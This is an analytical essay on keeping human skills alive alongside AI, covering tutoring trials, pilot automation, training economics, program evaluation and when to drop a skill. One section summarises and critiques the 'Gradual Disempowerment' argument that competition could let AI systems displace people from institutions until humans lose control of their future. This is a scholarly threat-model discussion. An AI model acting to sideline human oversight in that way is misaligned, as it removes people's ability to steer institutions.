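The oldest of the AI measures requires people to think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people decide which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping its flavor. A simulated AI made recommendations, some of them wrong. In one design, people had to choose an ingredient before the recommendation appeared. In a second they had to wait for it, and in a third they had to ask for it.

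People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when the recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, who were presumably more inclined to accept whatever the AI proposed.

That experiment didn't test what people could do afterwards without AI, but *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) did, in three experiments with the same kind of meal decisions.

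| What people received | Decisions at the time, compared with no help | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | better | none found |
| The same, after making their own choice | better | none found |
| Explanation only | better | gains |

The second row weakens the case for having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Answering first may make them more alert to the AI's mistakes without teaching them anything, perhaps because they only check whether the two answers match. People who received an explanation without a recommendation had to use it to reach an answer. They made better decisions at the time and also learned, so here a measure that built skill did not reduce accuracy compared with working alone.

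A larger experiment from 2025 supports the same conclusion. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues had an AI system predict what a person would probably choose and explain how its own choice differed. Among 628 people, this improved later unaided decisions more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions with the AI less accurate. The tasks were short and online, and most people had little skill in them beforehand. The results show how AI can help novices learn, but not whether a specialist who uses it every day would keep their skills.

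### A tutor that gives hints

In the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), students with a GPT-4 chat assistant practised well and then did badly in the exam. A third group used a tutor that ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. For each problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, the mistakes students commonly make and suggestions for dealing with them.

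| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI | What the students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower | had not done worse |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | no clear difference | had done better |

The guarded tutor raised practice scores more than the unguarded one and removed nearly all of the harm. On this evidence, protecting a skill need not make results worse at first, so the tutor is an exception to the worse-before-better pattern.

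This exception is limited, because the tutor protected learning but didn't add to it. Its students scored more than twice as high in practice as those who had only their books and notes, but did only about as well as them in the exam half an hour or so later. They also overestimated their own ability.

The comparison between the two assistants is also less fair than it looks. The unguarded assistant was not given the solutions and got only about half the problems right, so students who copied from it often copied errors. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. A student who copied from one would score close to 100% in practice, so a tutor that made her work for each answer would probably lower her practice score. The 2023 trial found no such drop, but one could appear now because the AI has improved.

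In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through the material step by step. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time, and said they felt more engaged. But the study compared the tutor with a class, not with an assistant that simply gives answers. It also tested students shortly after the lesson, and experiments on mixed practice show that the order of two methods can reverse within a week.

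In both trials people had to build the tutor, and staff did much of the work before any student logged in, by writing the solutions and hints. That effort is small for a school that sets the same algebra every year. A law firm or an engineering office whose problems are new each time has no stock of correct solutions to give a tutor, so its easiest way to protect skill may be to have people do some of the work alone.

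### Unaided hours and airline pilots

Setting aside time for unaided work is the simplest measure, but there is little direct evidence about it. The models of delegation suggest that doing a fifth of the work unaided is too little to preserve most of a skill. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though other factors may have caused the decline.

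Studies of memory offer some guidance on how to space practice. In an experiment that Dunlosky and colleagues describe, students relearned Spanish words in six sessions held back to back, a day apart or 30 days apart. The 30-day group did worst at the start of every session, because it had forgotten more in between, but best on a final test 30 days after the last session. A later study of trivia facts found that the best gap between two study sessions was about 10–20% of the time people wanted to remember the facts. Remembering something for a year would then take sessions five to ten weeks apart. It is unknown whether this holds for reading a balance sheet or diagnosing a fault.

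Airlines have the longest experience with this problem, because autopilots have flown most of a typical flight for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors in flight data and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, suggesting they do so when the workload was low. Flying by hand is less precise and takes more attention, but at those times there is room for both. Simulators reduce the drawbacks further. The airline still gives up pilots' time and pays for the machine, but mistakes don't put passengers at risk.

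Studies of pilots suggest that practice matters for some skills but not all. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice and training predicted how well they did, but total flying experience did not. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand control and instrument scanning mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had far more trouble with the mental tasks that automation handles for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed.

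If that result holds more widely, time spent flying by hand protects the skill that fades least. An airline would do better to have pilots work out where they are and what comes next, whether or not the autopilot is holding the aircraft steady. In office work, the equivalent might be to reach a diagnosis or judgment unaided and leave the typing to the AI. But neither study compared having a manual-flying policy with not having one. Support for such policies comes from comparisons of pilots who happened to practise more or less, and from regulators' judgment.

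### Who pays for the dip

Keeping people practised reduces their employer's output now, and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that an analyst produces half as much per hour without AI as with it. If she works without it for a tenth of her hours, her output falls by 5%. If AI improves until she is ten times as productive with it as without, working without it for a tenth of her hours reduces her output by 9%. The loss grows as AI improves, but it can't exceed 10%. People who buy her reports can't tell that she is still able to write them by herself.

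Economists have long had an explanation for why firms underinvest in such skills. Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that an employer has no reason to pay for general training, which is equally useful elsewhere, because other firms will bid up the worker's wage until it matches her new value. In an invented example, unaided practice costs a firm $5,000 in lost output in the first year and makes the analyst worth $2,000 a year more for the next ten, a total gain of $20,000. But if the firm has to raise her salary by $1,600 a year to keep rivals from hiring her, it keeps only $4,000 of that gain, which is less than the practice cost.

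In Becker's account, workers pay for general training by accepting lower wages while they learn, as apprentices do. Some airlines require pilots who leave early to repay part of the cost of their training. Still, firms pay for a good deal of general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, attribute this to the difficulty of changing jobs and to wages that rise less than productivity, so that the firm keeps part of the gain. The analyst's employer would make a profit on her practice if a raise of $1,400 a year were enough to keep her.

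AI complicates this in one respect. Employers pay more for unaided skill only if they can see it and want it. If nearly all analysts work with AI, an outside firm may pay nothing extra for one who can manage without it, and she then has little reason to give up pay or a good quarterly review to stay in practice. Her own firm no longer risks losing her to a rival over this skill, but it has little reason to maintain the skill either.

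The remaining beneficiaries are people outside the firm. When a doctor notices that the software has missed a tumor, the patient gains most. Passengers gain from a pilot who can fly after the automation fails, but they don't choose an airline by how often its crews practise. Liability makes the firm bear some of the losses from accidents, but only when someone can show that a person in better practice would have caught the error. That is difficult to show if nobody measured the missing skill.

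A rule that binds every firm prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping practice. American airline pilots must make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, and must pass regular checks, even if their employer objects to the expense. Such rules work best where a skill is easy to define and test. They are much harder to write for editors or financial analysts, who could easily complete a required number of hours of unaided work without maintaining their skills.

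### Whether competition removes people from the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument about incentives to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests tolerably well partly because they could not function without people. Firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could influence them by withholding labor or cooperation, as well as through their votes and purchases.

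If AI systems become cheaper and better at these roles, institutions will need people less. An organization that insists on human judgment will then be slower or more expensive than its rivals, and will lose customers, funding or influence to them. Each replacement looks reasonable to whoever makes it. The effects also spread to politics, since firms that depend less on workers can use their money to shape laws, and governments that depend less on their citizens' taxes have less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control over their future even if no AI system seizes power and nobody decides that it should happen.

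The dip may therefore never end for measures that keep people practised. In the worse-before-better pattern, a patient firm eventually gets ahead, but here it falls further behind each year as unaided work becomes relatively more expensive, and the benefit goes to a society that can't compensate it. Rahmandad's simulations of competing firms produced a similar result for long-term investment in general, though only in crowded markets where budgets followed sales closely.

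One objection is that the argument assumes human involvement is only a cost. A hospital or bank whose staff can catch a serious AI error may avoid losses far larger than 5% of its output, and would then outcompete rivals whose staff had lost that skill. This is the usual argument for maintaining a skill, and it holds as long as people can catch errors that the AI can't. It weakens as AI systems get better at checking one another, which is the future Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

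Many institutions also face less competition than the argument requires. Universities, public hospitals and firms with loyal customers can bear a 5% cost for years, and governments rarely collapse. Airlines compete fiercely on price, yet their pilots still practise because regulators in most countries require it. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that rules last only while the people who want them have influence over the state, and that a country with strict rules may lose ground to one without them. But they don't estimate how quickly an institution that keeps people in the work would lose ground, and a penalty of 1% a year leaves much more time to agree on common rules than a penalty of 20%.

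Another difficulty is that competence does not guarantee influence. An analyst who practises every week may be able to spot a bad recommendation but work in a firm where nobody has to listen to her, and shareholders and voters can keep control of institutions whose daily work they could never do. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where influence comes from, unaided practice protects it only in jobs where the practised person can also stop the AI.

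## Telling a temporary dip from a program that has failed

Anyone whose program is failing can say that things have to get worse before they get better. In *Why No Pain No Gain Should Set Alarm Bells Ringing* (2016), the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli describes how a doctor in Corsica told him to take more of his medicine and expect more pain. The pain continued as predicted, so he trusted the doctor and waited two more days, but he had appendicitis. A doctor who has no idea what is wrong risks nothing by predicting more pain, because continued pain confirms the prediction and a recovery pleases the patient.

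Researchers can slip into the same reasoning. In *The Capability Trap*, Landry and Sterman (2017) argue that American health care costs so much partly because it neglects prevention. Yet in their data on eleven rich countries, only Canada spends a larger share of national income on preventive care than the United States. They reply that this strengthens the theory, because the United States spends little on social services, which also affect health. They also discuss a randomized study in which health insurance did not measurably lower people's blood pressure or cholesterol, and suggest that better health takes more than two years to build.

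Both explanations may be right. But if low spending on prevention would have supported the theory, and high spending supports it too, the spending figures are not evidence for it. Landry and Sterman do say they are offering hypotheses for others to test.

Waiting for a program to recover also means expecting a better result than programs usually get. Rossi (1987), a sociologist, reviewed twenty years of evaluations of large social programs and proposed an "Iron Law" that the expected net effect of such a program is zero. He added that better evaluations were more likely to find no effect. Pump maintenance is better understood than most social programs, so a maintenance program is probably more likely to work.

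Suppose 10 of every 100 programs would bring a lasting gain, and all 100 take people away from production at first. After three months all 100 show a dip, so a manager who sees a dip still has only a one in ten chance that her program is good. Suppose she can also check for an early sign of progress that appears in 8 of the 10 good programs but only 9 of the 90 useless ones. If her program shows it, the chance rises to 8 in 17, or 47%. A second sign, equally accurate and independent of the first, would raise it to about 88%.

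### A forecast that can turn out wrong

To make the claim testable, a program's defenders have to say beforehand how far output will fall, how long it will stay down, and what will improve in the meantime. The last of these is a leading sign, a measure that improves before output recovers if the program is working. For the worker in the month-by-month example who raised her improvement time to nine hours, the forecast would be a drop of 25 units and a recovery within five months. Her leading sign would be output per hour of production, which should be up 11% by month three, when her weekly output is still 4% below normal. If output per hour had not risen by then, she would have little reason to expect a recovery in month five.

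The Washington subway came close to making such a forecast in 2016. After fires in its tunnels, its general manager announced a plan to do three years of maintenance in about one. Trains would stop at midnight on weekdays, and large sections of track would close for weeks at a time in 16 "safety surges". Riders knew roughly what they would lose and for how long. Landry and Sterman, who wrote before the results were in, do not mention any measure that was supposed to improve along the way, such as the number of electrical faults.

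It also helps if a program's advocates can say where it would not work. Arthur Schneiderman, who led quality improvement at Analog Devices, recalls in strategy+business' *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?* that he asked two instructors about the limits of their methods. An American consultant told him that researchers could quickly cure cancer if they only used the tools. A Japanese expert, asked whether the tools could find the causes of recessions, said they didn't work on that kind of problem. The Japanese expert's claims about factories deserve more trust because he acknowledged a limit.

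### A review date from the improvement half-life

Schneiderman also found a way to estimate how fast a good program should improve a process. In 1984, he replotted figures from a team at Yokogawa Hewlett-Packard that had spent years reducing soldering defects on circuit boards. *Origin of Schneiderman's Half-life Method* reports that the defect rate started at 0.4% and halved every 3.6 months. He called this halving time the half-life, then collected nearly 100 examples from other well-run programs. Each had a constant half-life, which depended on how complex the process was.

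Schneiderman's *The Half-life/Complexity Matrix* reports average half-lives from one month for the simplest processes to 22 months for the most complex. Links with other departments and firms slowed improvement two to three times as much as difficult technology did. Sterman's summary of the estimates gives several years for product development, so 22 months may be too short for the longest projects.

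In an invented example, three processes each start with 400 defects a month.

| Half-life | Defects after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 6 | almost none |
| 9 months | 317 | 252 | 159 |
| 22 months | 364 | 331 | 274 |

Defects also vary by chance from month to month. If they usually stay within 60 of their average, a drop of 120 is hard to attribute to chance. Defects should fall that far by about month 5 in a process with a nine-month half-life and by about month 11 in one with a 22-month half-life, so a manager who reviewed the slower process at month 5 would learn almost nothing.

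Schneiderman took the benchmarks from programs he considered exemplary, so most programs will be slower. He warns that many organizations fall well short and are tempted to blame the targets instead of their own methods. He writes that competition will eventually settle which is at fault, but a manager can't wait for that. She could decide in advance to continue if her team improves at least half as fast as the benchmark. With a benchmark half-life of nine months, a team that started with 400 defects would have 200 at month 9 if it matched the benchmark, about 283 if it improved at half that speed, and still 400 if it made no progress.

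When a program misses a target, someone should also ask why before anybody cancels it. After the soldering team had halved its defects more than seven times, the time needed to halve them again lengthened to about eight months. Most of the remaining defects came from the design of the boards, so the team needed to bring in the designers.

The manufacturing program that Repenning and Sterman studied at the carmaker would have looked slow by this measure, because the plants' average cycle time halved only about every 21 months. But the pilot plant halved its cycle time within a year, so a review of that plant would have shown early that the program was working.

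Some problems may have no half-life. In strategy+business, Schneiderman asks whether improvement fails above a certain level of complexity. He argues that if people don't know what causes a problem, they can't tell whether their correction worked or something else changed. He mentions a study that found the average American corporation reorganizes every four years, so a slow program seldom runs for long without interference.

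### Separating the program from everything else

A firm can deal with much of that interference by comparing people in the program with people outside it. Suppose a firm wants its 60 analysts who use AI to work without it one day a week to preserve their skills. Their everyday output is a poor measure of their skill because the AI may be doing the work, so the firm has to test everyone regularly on cases they solve alone. The graders should not know who has been practising. Profit would be an even worse measure, as the case of Analog Devices in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* suggests.

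If the firm can't leave anyone out for good, it can stagger the start, using a lottery to divide the analysts into three groups of 20 that begin in January, April and July. The average weekly outputs below are invented.

| Group | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in January | 124 | 118 |
| Starts in April | 130 | 118 |
| Starts in July | 130 | 124 |

The April group's output falls by 12 units when it starts the unaided day. The July group, which has not started, loses 6 units in the same months because business is slow, so the unaided day accounts for only 6 of the April group's 12. A manager who looked only at the April group would blame the unaided day for the whole loss.

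Real figures would be noisier. If analysts typically differ from the average by 25 units, the averages of two groups of 20 will typically differ by about 8 units by chance, which is more than the effect the firm is looking for. Comparing each analyst with her own earlier record over many weeks would reduce the noise. The firm also loses its comparison once the July group starts, so if a difference in skill takes a year to show, the firm has to keep one group waiting that long.

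When output falls but scores on the unaided tests rise, the program fits the worse-before-better pattern. If the scores stay flat instead, that suggests the unaided day takes time without building skill. Rising scores are necessary but not enough to show that the program is working, because people might be getting better at something the job doesn't need.

The firm should also write down a stopping rule that specifies what result will end the program. For example, it might review the program at month nine and continue if unaided scores are at least 10% higher than in the waiting group. If they are not, it might allow one three-month extension, for a stated reason, and then stop. Such a rule keeps the person in charge from endlessly asking for another quarter. If it also specifies how large a loss of output would justify stopping early, it keeps a nervous executive from canceling a good program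 in month two. Somebody other than the head of the program should apply the rule.

### Recognizing a trap from outside

Outsiders seldom get to run such a test, so they have to judge from public records whether a struggling service is in a capability trap or has some other problem. Total spending is a poor guide, because two systems can have equal budgets even though one spends almost all its money on emergencies and the other spends mostly on prevention and upgrades. Landry and Sterman make this point in reply to some commentators who concluded that nothing is wrong with American infrastructure because public spending on it stayed at about 2.4% of national income from 1956 to 2014.

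To tell a temporary dip from a failed program, outsiders look at what the money pays for. At the Washington subway, federal inspectors found that staff had missed scheduled maintenance and that contractors sometimes had to redo jobs. A former general manager said that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session would not show up, because their managers needed them for something more important. An outsider can count repeated repairs, skipped training and a growing backlog.

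A service that is simply short of money would show many of the same signs as one in a trap, since it can afford only the urgent work. But an organization in a trap could do better on its existing budget if it got through the dip. A temporary grant might therefore help distinguish the two, because the improvement should outlast the money only if the organization was in a trap. The test can still mislead if the money stops too soon, as it did on the simulated MIT campus, where the gains from five years of extra money faded.

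Spending records can sometimes rule out a simple lack of money as the cause of a decline. Between 2009 and 2011 the United States spent $20.4 billion on new roads, which added 1% to the network, and $16.5 billion on repairing the other 99%. Over about the same period, the share of roads in good condition fell from 41% to 37%. Governments could have spent the construction money on repairs. But Landry and Sterman attribute the choice to build partly to politicians who like opening new roads, which is a different cause from pressure to meet a target.

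The collapsed I-35 bridge in Minneapolis is one of their opening examples, but they give no maintenance history for it. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2008 that the main cause was a design error that left some of the steel plates joining the beams too thin from the day the bridge opened. More maintenance would not have corrected that error.

Child protection is harder to classify. Low pay makes it difficult to hire caseworkers, so each one has more families to look after, and more caseworkers quit. One agency lost 90 social workers, nearly a third of its staff, after the death of a child who had recently returned to her mother. This is a reinforcing loop, but overwork and fear can drive it without anyone cutting training to meet a target. Higher pay and more staff might be enough to stop it.

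Florida's record looks more like the trap, because the quick measures improved while the slower ones got worse. From 2000 to 2013, the share of reunited children who went home within a year rose from 48% to 71%. Meanwhile, children returning to foster care rose from 12% to 23% of all removals, and maltreatment in care rose sevenfold, though it remained below 1%. But the state was also handing its foster care to private agencies, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

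The best evidence comes from Michigan, where a 1992 pilot program gave families intensive help for a limited time. About 81% of the families reunited successfully, compared with 60% in a comparison group, and the cost over 18 months was $3,830 per child, compared with $9,113. This is a strong sign that the investment pays, but it doesn't show why the state hadn't made it before. Either pressure to close cases or a lack of money would have kept a department from running such a program.

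Landry and Sterman write that escaping the trap in services like foster care always takes extra resources, because caseworkers can't stop protecting children while they train. The remedy for a trap therefore starts with adding resources, as the remedy for a shortage does. They also say that no strong research exists on how deep or long the dip would be in foster care, so nobody can yet forecast it to test the theory there.

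### When the dip never ends

The test is different for a program that keeps people practised while AI does most of their work, because their skill may help only when the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake that they catch. The dip is then ongoing, like an insurance premium, and nobody should promise a date when it will end.

This makes it even easier to defend a useless measure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes the same difficulty in computer security. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation proves that a system is secure. So nobody can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, since a system that has done without it may just have been lucky. Likewise, if staff went ten years without practice and nothing went wrong, that would not refute the claim that they must stay in practice.

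A homeowner doesn't judge fire insurance by whether her house burned down last year. She compares the premium with the size and likelihood of the loss, and a firm can do the same with skill. Suppose an analyst produces 130 units a week with AI. Without it, she produces 100 if she has kept in practice and 50 if she has not. Working one day in five without AI gives her 104 units from the other four days and 20 from the unaided day, or 124 in total. The practice costs 6 units in every week that the AI works and saves 50 in every week that it is down. If the AI is down for w weeks a year, the two balance when

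6 × (52 − w) = 50 × w

This gives about 5.6 weeks a year, more than a tenth of the time. Few firms would keep a tool that unreliable, so on these figures outages alone don't justify the practice, though the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Cost per week with AI | Saved per week without AI | Break-even outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50 | 5.6 weeks |
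| Output with AI rises to 200 | 20 | 50 | 14.9 weeks |
| Practice keeps unaided output at only 70 | 12 | 20 | 19.5 weeks |
| Half a day of practice a week is enough | 3 | 50 | 2.9 weeks |
| Work lost in an outage costs three times as much | 6 | 150 | 2.0 weeks |

The third row may be the most realistic, since the mathematical models of delegation suggest that doing a fifth of the work is too little practice to preserve most of a skill. The last row might describe a hospital, where patients can't wait for the system to come back. A single long outage would matter less than the table implies, because unpractised people would start to relearn the work. An outage of a few hours would also matter less if the work could wait until the next day.

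### Adding the errors that people catch

Mistakes by the AI may matter more than outages. If the AI is down for one week a year, the practice uses 306 units and saves 50, a net loss of 256. Suppose that a serious error loses the firm 130 units, a full week's work, if it reaches a client, and that an analyst catches 60% of such errors with practice and 30% without it. The practice then saves 39 units on average for each serious error the AI makes, so it makes up for the loss if the AI makes at least 6.6 such errors a year in her work. If each error loses 1,300 units, two errors in three years are enough.

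The catch rates of 60% and 30% are guesses, but a firm could measure its own. It could slip known errors into the AI's output, count how many each group finds, and remove the rest before they reach a client. It could also switch the AI off for a day, without warning, for some practised and some unpractised people. That would replace the 100 and the 50 with real numbers, and a log of outages would supply another. If the practised group did no better on either test, the firm would have good reason to drop or change the measure. The chance of a rare, very costly failure would remain a guess, but managers would at least have to state it.

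Better AI weakens the case for practice because people give up more output by working a day without it, and because it makes fewer errors. But the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot, or the most harmful because everybody has stopped looking. If a tool's serious errors fall from ten a year to one while each does ten times the harm, practice is worth as much as before, provided that people can still catch the errors.

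### When to let a skill go

If outages last a week a year and other checks catch the errors, the analyst's firm gains 256 units a year, about two weeks of her output, by giving up the practice. She could also use the unaided day to learn something that AI does badly. Most people who can no longer do long division on paper have lost little. Caosun and Aral's model also allows for such cases when the AI is strong enough.

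The argument holds best where the firm has another way to cope when the tool fails. A second AI system will do if the two are unlikely to fail together, which may not be true of products built on the same model. If the work can wait, the firm doesn't need a backup. The firm also needs another way to notice the tool's errors. A program can check whether an invoice adds up, so the firm doesn't need a clerk who can do the sum, but a wrong diagnosis may be noticed only when the patient gets worse.

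A skill that people can relearn in a week is also much safer to drop than one that takes ten years. A firm can more safely drop a skill that is slow to relearn if it keeps a few experts. Keeping two of ten analysts in practice costs a fifth as much as keeping all ten, and the firm still has someone to handle the hardest cases and teach the others. It should also check whether a skill it still needs depends on the one it is dropping. An analyst who never builds forecasts may gradually lose the ability to judge them, even if judging them is now her whole job.

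Finally, the people who gain from dropping the skill should also bear the loss, and they don't when patients or clients are harmed by the missed errors. A firm may also plan to hire skilled people if it ever needs them. That works for one firm, but if its competitors all make the same plan, there will be nobody left to hire.
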